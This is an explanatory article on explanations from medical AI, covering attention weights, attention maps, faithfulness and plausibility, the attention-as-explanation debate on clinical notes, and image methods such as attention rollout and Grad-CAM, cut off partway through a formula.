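# Clinically meaningful explanations from medical AI, and why attention maps fall short of them

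## What an explanation of a medical AI output is

Medical AI systems take in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or the notes from a hospital stay, and return an output like a diagnosis, a risk score or a draft report. Many also return what is usually called an explanation, which the developer offers as the reason for the output. It may be a coloured patch over the image, a list of findings or a few sentences of text. A doctor can infer very little from the name "explanation" about what it contains or whether to believe it.

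The demand for explanations grew with neural networks. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, points out that older systems used features that developers chose by hand, so people could follow how they reached a result. A deep network learns its own features, and its internal numbers mean nothing to a reader.

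Most medical AI outputs come from four kinds of model. An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as 0.87 for pneumonia. A model of patient records makes predictions from tables of test results, diagnosis codes or clinicians' notes. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) covers one that uses tabular and biomarker data. A large language model is trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece, which lets it answer clinical questions in prose. A vision-language model takes images as well as text and also answers in text.

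*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) describes a chest X-ray system that combines several of these. An image network turns the X-ray into a 7×7 grid, with 1,024 numbers for each cell. One branch pools the grid and returns a probability for each finding. The other branch passes the grid and the predicted finding to a text generator, which writes a sentence in support of that finding. The sentence therefore comes after the decision it appears to justify.

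### Attention weights and attention maps

Attention is a calculation inside a network. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it to help with long sentences, which earlier translation networks had to squeeze into a single list of numbers (a vector) of fixed length. Their network keeps one vector $h_j$ for each word $j$ and computes a fresh average of these vectors at each step of its output. For one such step, with the network in state $s$, the calculation is

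$$e_j = a(s, h_j), \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{\exp(e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad c = \sum_j \alpha_j h_j$$

A small scoring network $a$ gives each word a score $e_j$ for how well it matches the current state. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights $\alpha_j$, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The last formula uses the weights to average the word vectors, and the network continues its computation from the average $c$.

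Take three words from a doctor's note, with scores of 2, 1 and 0:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| crackles | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| fever | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and each weight is a word's share of that total. A word's contribution to the average depends on its vector as well as its weight, so the last column doesn't show that "crackles" made up two thirds of the reason. Suppose one entry in the three vectors is 0.1 for "crackles", 2.0 for "fever" and 0.5 for "Tuesday". Multiplying these by the weights gives 0.07, 0.49 and 0.05, so "fever" contributes about seven times as much to that entry of the average as "crackles" does, despite its much smaller weight.

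The weights are also purely relative. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 produce the same three weights as 2, 1 and 0, because only the differences between scores matter. Even a note with nothing relevant in it gets weights that sum to 1. Each weight applies to a word's vector, not to the word alone, and in the design of Bahdanau and colleagues that vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the neighbouring words. In the phrase "no fever", the vector at "fever" can also include information about the "no", but a reader who sees only "fever" highlighted cannot tell whether it does.

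Later networks run the attention calculation many times. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) described the transformer, the design behind large language models. It computes each score as the dot product of two learned vectors, a query and a key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in each. Each layer runs eight of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. The half of the network that reads the input has six layers and so produces 48 sets of weights, and the half that writes the output produces more. Anyone who wants a single attention map has to pick one set or find a way to merge them.

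An attention map displays a network's attention weights as colour over its input. In text, darker shading on a word means a larger weight. With images, the network usually works on a coarse grid. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) used a network that wrote captions for photographs, with one weight for each cell of a 14×14 grid. To lay these 196 weights over a picture 224 pixels wide, they enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it. The smooth outline of the bright area therefore comes from the blurring. They also note that the regions of the photograph feeding neighbouring cells overlap heavily, so the edge of a bright patch does not mark the limit of what the network took in.

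"Heatmap" is a broader term than "attention map" and covers any overlay that scores regions of an input by importance. The scores can come from attention weights, from gradients (how strongly the output responds to small changes in the network's internal values), or from occlusion (hiding a region and measuring how much the output changes). Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights explain an output at all.

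### One X-ray, four explanations

The following case is invented. A 67-year-old woman has had fever and a cough for three days. Her chest X-ray shows a pale patch low in the right lung, and she does have pneumonia there. One corner of the film carries the word PORTABLE, which marks images from a mobile machine at the bedside. An image classifier returns "pneumonia" with a probability of 0.87. Four explanations of that output might look like this:

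- Attention map: warm colours over the lower right lung, and a fainter spot on the corner with the word PORTABLE.
- List of findings: consolidation (air spaces full of fluid or pus) in the right lower lobe, 0.91; pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 0.12; enlarged heart, 0.08.
- Altered image: the same film without the pale patch, for which the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.87 to 0.21.
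- Written rationale: "Consolidation in the right lower lobe, in keeping with pneumonia."

The map marks a place but leaves the viewer to work out what is there, while the list and the sentence name it. The list and the sentence are both rationales, which state the reasons offered for an output in words or named findings. The altered image, or counterfactual image, is a claim about what would have changed the result. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on language models in clinical use, warns that a counterfactual explanation may be of no clinical use if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive alteration. In the invented case, one would also want to know that the software removed the patch and left the corner alone.

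### Faithfulness, plausibility and medical soundness

All four explanations look reasonable, but nothing so far shows which part of the film produced the 0.87. Hospitals tend to use mobile machines for patients too ill to travel to the X-ray department, so a classifier could do fairly well by responding to the word PORTABLE. Faithfulness is how far an explanation reflects what actually produced the model's output, and it determines whether the explanation would reveal this. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers often conflated the two, and later work on medical explanations relies heavily on their definitions.

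Explanations in medicine also need medical soundness, which means that what they say about the patient and about medicine is correct. Kayser and colleagues called this "explanation correctness" and distinguished it from faithfulness and plausibility. They measured it by having three radiologists rate each explanation from 1 to 7.

An explanation can have any one of these properties and lack the other two. Suppose that the classifier really does respond to the word PORTABLE:

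- A heatmap that lights up only that corner is faithful. No clinician would find it convincing, and the word is no sign of pneumonia.
- The sentence "A small effusion beside the right lung supports infection" is plausible, since effusions often accompany pneumonia. This film shows no effusion, and the classifier used nothing of the kind.
- The sentence "The outline of the right half of the diaphragm has vanished" could be medically sound, because consolidation in the lower lobe has that effect. A student who has never learned the sign would shrug at it, and it played no part in the output.

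A radiologist would find the sentence about the diaphragm convincing, which shows how much plausibility depends on the reader. Lago and colleagues describe a case similar to the faithful heatmap, in which a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap of that background would match no tumour outline but would still correctly show the classifier's behaviour. The sentence about the effusion is an example of a failure that Jacovi and Goldberg discuss in text generators trained on human-written explanations. Such training rewards sentences that resemble what people write, but it guarantees nothing about the model whose output they accompany.

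There is some evidence that this gap is wide in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) examined the clinical concepts that language models cited in support of their answers. Only 19.2 per cent of the 156 symptoms actually drove the answer. Anatomical concepts had the highest rate, at 31.8 per cent of 170. A correct answer therefore does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can also give a wrong answer with an accurate account of how it got there. That may be the most valuable kind of explanation, since it exposes the error.

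The three properties need different tests. Researchers can test whether an explanation is plausible by asking its intended readers, and whether it is medically sound by asking experts or checking it against a reliable diagnosis. Faithfulness has to be tested with experiments on the model, such as erasing the parts of the input that a heatmap ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge by eye whether an explanation reflects a model, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need an explanation.

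These experiments also rely on assumptions. The erasure test assumes that parts of the input contribute independently of one another, which is doubtful for a diagnosis based on a combination of signs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all current measures of faithfulness as proxies whose assumptions differ and whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models. An explanation is also simpler than the model it describes, so it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given use.

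Terms vary across this literature. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity", and they use "plausibility" for agreement with expert annotations, as when a heatmap highlights the area a radiologist has outlined as the lesion. This is closer to medical soundness than to persuasiveness. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) uses "plausibility" for how well an explanation agrees with the user's prior knowledge, which is closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. Depending on the paper, a high plausibility score can therefore mean that a map is in the right place or only that doctors liked it.

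### Whether the explanation helps

A fourth question, for clinicians, is whether the explanation leads to a better decision. Lago and colleagues argue that only studies with medical professionals can answer it. In one design they suggest, clinicians do the same task with and without the explanation, and a useful explanation should make them more accurate or faster. Kayser and colleagues likewise measured how often clinicians judged the AI's suggestion correctly. They did not rely on clinicians' stated preferences, because a person may prefer a type of explanation that makes the AI easier to misread.

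Helpfulness is also distinct from the other properties. The heatmap on the word PORTABLE looks absurd but could be very helpful, since it gives the clinician grounds to disregard the 0.87 and shows the developer what to repair. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose heatmap highlights random content words whenever its output is correct and random punctuation marks whenever its output is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking maps and distrust the odd ones, and their decisions would improve even though every map would be false as an account of the model.

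Lago and colleagues would make a study with clinicians the last test of an explanation method before it reaches a hospital, partly because clinicians' time is expensive. The method would first have to give stable results on similar images, agree with expert annotations and reflect the model. Under that rule, the imaginary punctuation heatmap would never reach a clinician, even though it helps. Rejecting it seems right for medicine, because it helps only as long as the map's appearance correlates with whether the output is correct. If that correlation failed at another hospital, the maps there would look as sensible as before.

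## Attention weights in models of patient records and notes

An electronic patient record is a long series of dated diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures, test results and free-text notes. In the mid-2010s, predicting illness from these records meant trading accuracy against readability. Logistic regression multiplies each entry by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results, so a person can see what raised the risk, but in its usual form it ignores the order of events. A recurrent neural network processes the entries in order, updating a list of numbers as it goes. It tends to predict better, but a person can't easily see what raised the risk. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) proposed attention in *RETAIN* as a way to get both accuracy and readability.

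### Attention as a built-in explanation

Their model, RETAIN, represents each visit to a doctor by the medical codes recorded for it. Each code has a learned vector, and a visit's vector is the sum of its codes' vectors. Two recurrent networks read the visits backwards, from the latest to the earliest. One produces an attention weight $\alpha_j$ for each visit $j$, through a softmax. The other produces a list of numbers $\beta_j$ that scales each entry of the visit's vector. The model adds up the scaled vectors and computes the patient's risk from the total.

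Because the recurrent networks produce only the weights, and the remaining steps are multiplication and addition, the risk score (before its conversion to a probability) splits into one contribution per code, plus a constant. For code $k$ in visit $j$, the contribution is

$$\omega_{j,k} = \alpha_j \, w^{\top}(\beta_j \odot e_k)\, x_{j,k}$$

Here $e_k$ is the code's vector, $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry, $w$ holds the output layer's coefficients, and $x_{j,k}$ is 1 if the code appears in the visit and 0 otherwise. Choi and colleagues pointed out that $\alpha_j$ alone shows which visit was influential but not why, since one visit can contain many codes. Several later systems still displayed only the attention weights.

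RETAIN's developers tested it on records from Sutter Health, a US health system, with 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it (0.5 is guesswork, 1 is perfect). Logistic regression scored 0.79. RETAIN and an ordinary recurrent network both scored 0.87, so providing an explanation did not reduce accuracy.

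The evidence for the explanation itself was much more limited and came from one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then a heart rhythm disorder, valve disease and narrowed coronary arteries, and finally heart failure. The skin codes contributed little to the predicted risk of 24.7 per cent, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. When the researchers entered the same visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell to 9.0 per cent, which shows that the model responds to the order of visits.

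They also added two heart drugs to the original record, and the risk fell to 21.7 per cent. The contributions of valve disease and the rhythm disorder in the last visit shrank too, although those codes had not changed. In the formula, only changes in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can explain this, so the drugs lowered the risk partly by changing the weights on other codes. But contributions are calculated with the weights held fixed, so this effect is attributed to the diagnoses instead of the drugs. Even in a model built for the purpose, a code's contribution is not the same as the effect of adding it to the record.

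In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) used free text as input instead of codes. Their model, CAML, takes a discharge summary, the doctor's account of a hospital stay, and predicts which of 8,921 diagnosis and procedure codes apply. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records that most of the studies below also use. Different codes depend on different passages, so CAML computes a separate set of attention weights for each code. The passage with the largest weight serves as the explanation for that code.

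To check these passages, a physician read four short snippets for each of 100 predicted codes, one from each of four methods, without being told which method produced which. The physician marked every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark some as highly informative.

| Source of the snippet | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| CAML's attention weights | 46 | 22 |
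| Word match with the code's official description | 48 | 20 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| Network without attention | 36 | 13 |

CAML's attention did well against the other two predictive models, but the word match, which uses no predictive model, did equally well. It searches the summary for the four words most similar to the code's description, so it provides no information about how CAML reached its output. The comparison favoured the word match a little, because Mullenbach and colleagues left out the roughly 12 per cent of cases in which it found no match. The physician's ratings therefore measure whether a snippet is a plausible and medically sound reason for the code, and are not evidence of faithfulness. More than half of CAML's snippets failed even by that measure. For "systolic heart failure", for example, it picked a passage about a leaking heart valve, while logistic regression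 picked one that mentioned "systolic dysfunction".

*ClinicalBERT* (2019) predicted hospital readmission from notes using a transformer that computes 144 sets of attention weights. It illustrated the explanation with one of the 144 sets, in which "acute" and "chronic" had high weights in a sentence about heart failure.

Feng, Shaib and Rudzicz (2020), in *Explainable Clinical Decision Support from Text*, added a single attention layer near the end of a transformer model, with one weight per sentence. Their model predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with an AUC of 0.75, and death in intensive care with an AUC of 0.78. They then asked an expert physician to predict death or survival from the highest-weighted sentences alone, revealed one at a time. The physician made a prediction in 98.5 per cent of 255 cases, and 82.7 per cent of those predictions were correct. A correct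 prediction took about four sentences, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the text.

That is impressive compression, but the physician was right about 96.3 per cent of the survivors and only 69.2 per cent of the patients who died. The physician commented that a patient's apparently poor condition can point to opposite outcomes depending on what else is wrong, and a few extracted sentences leave out that context. The test also covered only cases that the model had predicted correctly, so it provides little evidence of how a doctor would interpret the highlighted sentences when the model is wrong.

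In a separate test, the physician rated 72.2 per cent of the selected sentences as helpful for understanding the mortality predictions. Feng and colleagues claimed that attention provides plausible rationales for practical use, but accepted that it may not fully explain the model. They had good reason for caution, because a dispute over attention had begun the year before.

### Testing the weights

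In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argue that if attention weights explain an output, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should lead to a different output. Most of their tests used a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions and then applies attention. The texts included film reviews, news stories and two sets of MIMIC-III discharge summaries, one for detecting diabetes and one for telling chronic from acute anaemia.

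For the correlation test, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and compared that ranking with two others. One used gradients. The other used leave-one-out, an occlusion test for text that deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. They scored agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of word pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in opposite orders. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they have no relation.

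The average $\tau$ between attention weights and gradients was 0.38 to 0.47 on the diabetes task and 0.42 to 0.43 on anaemia. Ignoring ties, a value of 0.42 means that the two rankings put 71 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a simpler network, which computes each word's vector from that word alone, the values rose to 0.68 and 0.81. The recurrent network's values were probably lower because it mixes neighbouring words into each vector, as in the "no fever" example.

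Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are an imperfect standard, so a poor match between attention and gradients could in principle reflect a flaw in the gradients. But the gradient and leave-one-out rankings agreed with each other considerably better than attention agreed with either.

The permutation test is a cruder check that randomly shuffles the attention weights among the words, keeps the rest of the network fixed and measures how much the output changes. Jain and Wallace found that the output often barely changed. For one negative film review, which the network scored at 0.01 on a scale from negative to positive, the median change was 0.006.

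Their last test searches on purpose for weights that differ as much as possible from the originals but leave the output almost unchanged. A small example shows why such weights can exist. Take the three words from the doctor's note in the previous section, "crackles", "fever" and "Tuesday", with their weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose this time that the rest of the network boils each word's vector down to one value, which is 1 for "crackles", 1 for "fever" and 0 for "Tuesday". The output is the weighted average of the values:

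$$0.665 \times 1 + 0.245 \times 1 + 0.090 \times 0 = 0.910$$

If the first two weights change places, the sum becomes

$$0.245 \times 1 + 0.665 \times 1 + 0.090 \times 0 = 0.910$$

A map of the original weights shows "crackles" as the main reason for the output, and a map of the swapped weights shows "fever", but the output is exactly the same. Any weights that give "crackles" and "fever" a total of 0.910 produce this output. Exchanging the weights of "fever" and "Tuesday" would change that total and lower the output to 0.755.

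Longer texts allow far more freedom to change the weights without changing the prediction. In a yes-or-no classifier like those Jain and Wallace tested, the final layer reduces each word's vector to one value $v_t$, and the prediction depends only on $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. Alternative weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and give the same $\sum_t \alpha_t v_t$. For $n$ words, the last two conditions are two equations in $n$ unknowns, which generally leaves $n-2$ independent ways to change the weights. The three-word note has one, while a diabetes summary of average length (1,858 words) has more than 1,800.

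In the film review, the original weights were highest on "waste", from the phrase "what a waste of time". The search found a different set of weights that favoured "was", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap of either is misleading.

Nearly identical attention weights can also accompany opposite results. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined language models instructed not to use a particular word. On average, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention when the model went on to use it and 0.012 when the model complied. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These are averages over many heads and layers and could hide a difference in one of them, but a single merged attention map would hide it too.

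### The same tests on clinical notes

In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) repeated the tests on five medical tasks. Three used notes from MIMIC-III to predict readmission within 30 days of leaving intensive care, death within a year, and which of 25 acute conditions a patient had. The other two used records of 7,174 patients who had hip or knee replacements at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict readmission for complications of the surgery.

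The correlations with gradients were modest again. Across the tasks, the average $\tau$ for the recurrent network ran from 0.24 to 0.49. The relation was statistically significant in every patient's notes, but with texts this long even a weak relation will be significant. The simple network that treats each word separately had a $\tau$ between 0.55 and 0.89.

For the permutation test, Jain and colleagues shuffled each patient's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output. They also ran the search for maximally different weights. For every network type they tried, the predictions stayed the same under both tests in a clear majority of cases. In one published example, a note mentioning respiratory failure and a tracheostomy (a surgical opening in the windpipe for breathing), the search rearranged the weights substantially, and the output went from 0.694 to 0.699.

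The simple network's attention weights agreed fairly well with gradients, but other weights gave the same predictions. So a good score on the correlation test does not mean the weights are the only ones that would produce the output.

In a new test, they fitted a logistic regression that uses only which words appear in the notes, and took the size of each word's coefficient as its importance score. A word's score is therefore the same in every patient's notes, whatever its context. They passed these scores through a softmax and used them in place of attention, both in a network that had already learned its own attention weights and in a new one that used the fixed scores throughout training. The table gives the AUC for each.

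| Task | No attention | Learned attention | Replaced after training | Fixed during training | Logistic regression alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Death within a year | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Knee surgery complications | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Hip surgery complications | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Acute conditions | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

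Attention improves a recurrent network's AUC by 8 to 13 points. The network mostly does about as well with weights from a different model, even though those can differ considerably from the learned ones. For acute conditions, however, replacing the weights lowered the AUC by five points, and the score on a stricter measure that focuses on finding the positive cases fell from 0.58 to 0.48, so the learned weights held useful information there that the replacements lacked.

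As the last column shows, plain logistic regression matched the recurrent network with attention on every task, and its coefficients are the numbers it uses to calculate each prediction. For these predictions, a hospital could have used a readable model without losing accuracy.

Jain and colleagues concluded that one should not treat attention weights as explanations of predictions from clinical notes. They rejected statements such as "the model predicted this because it attended to these words".

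### The case for the trained weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not the argument from alternative weights. They argued that the network computes attention weights with a component it learned together with all its other parts. Jain and Wallace bypassed that component and inserted alternative weights directly, separately for each text, but never produced a network that would compute those weights itself.

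The swapped weights in the three-word note are arithmetically possible, but the trained scoring network gave "crackles" a score of 2 and "fever" a score of 1. No one has shown a working model that gives more weight to "fever" and also handles every other note correctly. A long text has so many weights that it is not surprising a search can find another set for one text at a time. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false, and Wiegreffe and Pinter describe attention as one explanation rather than the only one.

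To support this, they first tested whether the network needs attention at all by forcing it to weight all words equally. Accuracy hardly changed on the news stories, so they dropped those tasks, since weights that barely affect accuracy can't show much about attention. The medical tasks had the largest drops. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flagged cases that are real with the share of real cases that the model flags, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 for anaemia.

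Next they tested whether the weights are informative outside the network that produced them. They built a much simpler network that looks at each word in isolation, supplied it with ready-made weights and trained it on the same task. If the weights were arbitrary, they would be of no help to it. The F1 scores were:

| Weights supplied to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 |
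| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| From the trained recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| From an adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The recurrent network's weights were more useful to the simple network than the weights it could learn itself. This is the strongest evidence for attention in the dispute, because it shows that the weights identify words that matter for the diagnosis and that another model can use them too.

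The adversarial network in the last row was their answer to their own objection. It is a complete network trained to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights, for all texts at once. For each text, its training minimises

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the original $b$. The second is the distance between their attention weights, with a minus sign so that training increases it. $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pushes the two sets of weights apart.

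Such networks exist. On the diabetes task, one adversary had the same F1 as the original, 0.775, and its predictions differed by only 0.015 on average. Its weights differed from the original's by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.409, a measure of distance that runs from 0 to about 0.693. The swap of "crackles" and "fever" would score 0.10, so this was a large change.

Wiegreffe and Pinter stressed that the adversary's weights guided the simple network poorly on diabetes, giving an F1 of 0.503 against 0.753 with the original model's weights. That is a fair point, but those weights came from a more extreme adversary, whose own F1 had fallen to 0.690. They report no such test for the milder adversary that matched the original's accuracy. For anaemia, the adversary's weights were far from the original's (0.576) but guided the simple network just as well. They suggest that anaemia is a special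 case because a few telltale words are enough to identify most positive cases.

Their conclusion depends on what one wants from an explanation. If the aim is a plausible rationale, nothing in the dispute rules out attention. They said the adversarial networks should concern anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a model links input to output. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Trained weights do contain information about which words tend to matter, but a high weight on a word does not establish that the word produced a particular patient's output.

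Serrano and Smith (2019) reached a similar view in *Is Attention Interpretable?* by changing the attention weights in trained text classifiers and recording the effect on the predictions. Higher weights went with larger effects in some respects, but there were many exceptions, and rankings based on gradients predicted the effects better than the weights did. They described attention as a noisy guide to importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

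### When retraining changes the explanation

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained the same network eight times from different random starting values, to see how much attention weights normally vary and whether the adversarial weights were unusual. For summaries without a diabetes code, the weights varied considerably between runs. This counted in favour of attention in the dispute, because it made the adversarial results look less remarkable. It is a problem for clinicians, however, because the map they read for such a summary can depend on the random starting values.

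Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *When Attention Fails*, studied this variation on a much larger scale. They trained 1,000 versions of one recurrent network with attention, from random starting values, on clinical time series, which contain many different measurements of each patient over time. The networks were trained to predict death and to sort patients into groups by severity of illness. For the same patient, the attention weights were significantly inconsistent across the 1,000 versions. Plots of the weights showed no steady focus on the same measurements at the same times.

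They took this as a challenge to the faithfulness of attention as well as its reliability. The result does not necessarily show that attention is unfaithful, because two networks with different starting values may compute their outputs in different ways, and each set of weights could then be a correct account of its own network. It does undermine the idea that the weights reveal something about the patient that any good model would find.

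Different attention weights can lead a doctor to act differently even when the predicted risk is the same. Suppose a hospital trains its pneumonia model twice, changing only the random seed, and the two versions end up with the original and the swapped weights from the three-word example. Both predict a risk of 0.910 for the same patient from the same note. With one version, the doctor sees "crackles" highlighted and listens to the chest again, but with the other, the doctor sees "fever" and orders blood cultures.

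The usual checks would not catch this. AUC depends only on a model's outputs, so it can be the same for both versions. Averaging over thousands of patients tends to cancel out random differences between individuals, so a developer may see a sensible list of top-ranked measurements even though the ranking for any one patient is unstable. The RETAIN paper's example of a single heart-failure patient cannot show whether the weights are stable either, because it comes from one trained model. A developer who wants to display attention weights could at least train several versions and check which highlights appear in most of them.

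### Repairs and replacements

Some researchers responded to the dispute by trying to make attention more faithful. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including training that pushes most weights to zero, extra training objectives for individual words, and scores that account for the size of each word's vector as well as its weight. The last addresses the problem from the previous section, where "fever" contributed more than "crackles" despite its smaller weight. Another option is to combine each weight with its gradient, which did better in Serrano and Smith's tests, according to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021). *Order in the Court* also cites other researchers who ask why anyone should work on making attention faithful when direct measures of importance already exist.

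*X-FEMR* (Huang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines a foundation model for health records, a newer kind of model that learns from millions of patient histories and can then serve many prediction tasks. The model, CLMBR-T-Base, has 141 million parameters and learned from 2.57 million records. At the end of the day of admission, it predicted whether a patient would stay in hospital for at least seven days and whether the patient would move to intensive care. The patient histories averaged about 2,400 events.

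Their method trains a second, smaller transformer, the surrogate, to reproduce the foundation model's outputs from the same inputs. They then apply SHAP to the surrogate, without using the foundation model's attention weights. SHAP is a standard method that gives each input a share of the prediction, based on how much the prediction changes on average when that input is added to various combinations of the others. Each event in the history gets its own value, so a blood test from last night can have a different value from the same test a year ago.

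Huang and colleagues report that the surrogate closely reproduces the foundation model's predictions. This is necessary for a faithful explanation but not sufficient. The adversarial networks of 2019 show that two networks can agree on almost every output and still weight the inputs very differently. SHAP explains the surrogate here, so its explanation applies to the foundation model only if the two models rely on the same events.

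They also propose a score for clinical alignment. They draw up a set $\mathcal{F}_c$ of entries that clinical evidence links to the outcome, within the set $\mathcal{F}$ of all entries from the SHAP analysis, and compute

$$R = \frac{\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}_c} c(f)}{\sum_{f \in \mathcal{F}} c(f)}$$

where $c(f)$ is the number of times that entry $f$ occurs in the patients' records. They report a ratio of 0.3 and describe it as a sign of good alignment. Taken at face value, it means that 70 per cent of the occurrences belong to entries outside the clinical list. The formula also counts how often an entry occurs and ignores how large its SHAP value is, so a common code can move the ratio more than an influential one.

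A higher ratio would not necessarily mean a better explanation, either. A faithful explanation of a model that relies on something with no clinical meaning, such as the word PORTABLE in the heatmap, would have a low ratio.

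## Attention maps in models of medical images

In a medical image, attention weights belong to square patches, whereas in a clinical note each weight belongs to a word that the reader can see. A developer has to merge thousands of these patch weights into one picture, and different ways of merging them can produce different pictures from the same model and X-ray.

### From patches to a picture

Most image models that use attention are vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to patches of an image instead of words. A common version, ViT-B/16, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14×14 grid of 196 patches and turns each patch into a vector. It adds one more vector, the classification token, which doesn't correspond to any patch. All 197 vectors exchange information through attention in every layer, and the network computes its prediction from the final state of the classification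 token.

The simplest map, last-layer attention, shows the 196 weights that the classification token gives to the patches in the final layer, usually averaged over the heads. But earlier layers have already mixed information from elsewhere in the image into each patch's vector, just as a text model mixes "no" into the vector for "fever" in "no fever".

Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout in 2020 to correct for this mixing. It follows the weights back through all $L$ layers. Each vector also carries its own previous content forward, so rollout adds an identity matrix $I$ to the attention weights $A^{(l)}$ of each layer, halves the sum and multiplies the layers together:

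$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(A^{(l)} + I\right), \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \hat{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

The classification token's row of $R$ is the map. A reduced version of the invented chest X-ray shows how this map can differ from last-layer attention. The image has two patches, one over the pale area in the lung and one over the word PORTABLE in the corner, and the network has two layers. In the last layer, the classification token gives the lung patch a weight of 0.8 and the corner patch 0.2, so the last-layer map is four times as bright on the lung. In the first layer, the lung patch gives a weight of 0.8 to the corner patch and 0.2 to itself, while the classification token and the corner patch each attend only to themselves.

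After the halving, the lung vector counts as 0.6 lung and 0.4 corner. The classification token counts as 0.5 itself, 0.4 lung vector and 0.1 corner vector. The lung's rollout score is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and the corner's is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.26, so the corner is now slightly brighter than the lung.

Rollout still treats a weight as an amount of influence, and it leaves out the content of the vectors and everything the network does between attention steps. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) describes it as empirically motivated, without a theoretical justification.

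Last-layer attention and rollout also produce maps that aren't specific to a label, which is an important limitation in medicine. The network computes attention weights before it scores the labels, so a model that returns both "pneumonia" and "enlarged heart" has the same attention map for both. Several methods make the map specific to a label by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the label's score. A large weight that has no effect on the pneumonia score then drops out of the pneumonia map. Grad-SAM works this way, and Gradient Attention Rollout includes the gradients in the rollout calculation.

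Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) took this further in what other researchers call the Chefer method. It starts from the score for one label and works backwards through the network, dividing the score among the parts that produced it. Every attention weight receives a relevance score $S$ in this way. For each layer, the method computes

$$\bar{A}^{(l)} = I + \mathrm{mean}_{h}\left[\max\left(0,\; \nabla A_h^{(l)} \odot S_h^{(l)}\right)\right]$$

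where $\nabla A_h$ holds the gradients for head $h$, and then multiplies the layers together as rollout does. Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, summarise the reasoning behind it: attention scores come only from the match between queries and keys, and a map of them discards the network's other components.

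### Grad-CAM

The main rival to attention maps needs no attention at all. Selvaraju and colleagues published Grad-CAM in 2017 for convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over the picture. The last convolutional layer produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each of which responds to some learned pattern. For a label $c$ with score $y^c$, Grad-CAM computes

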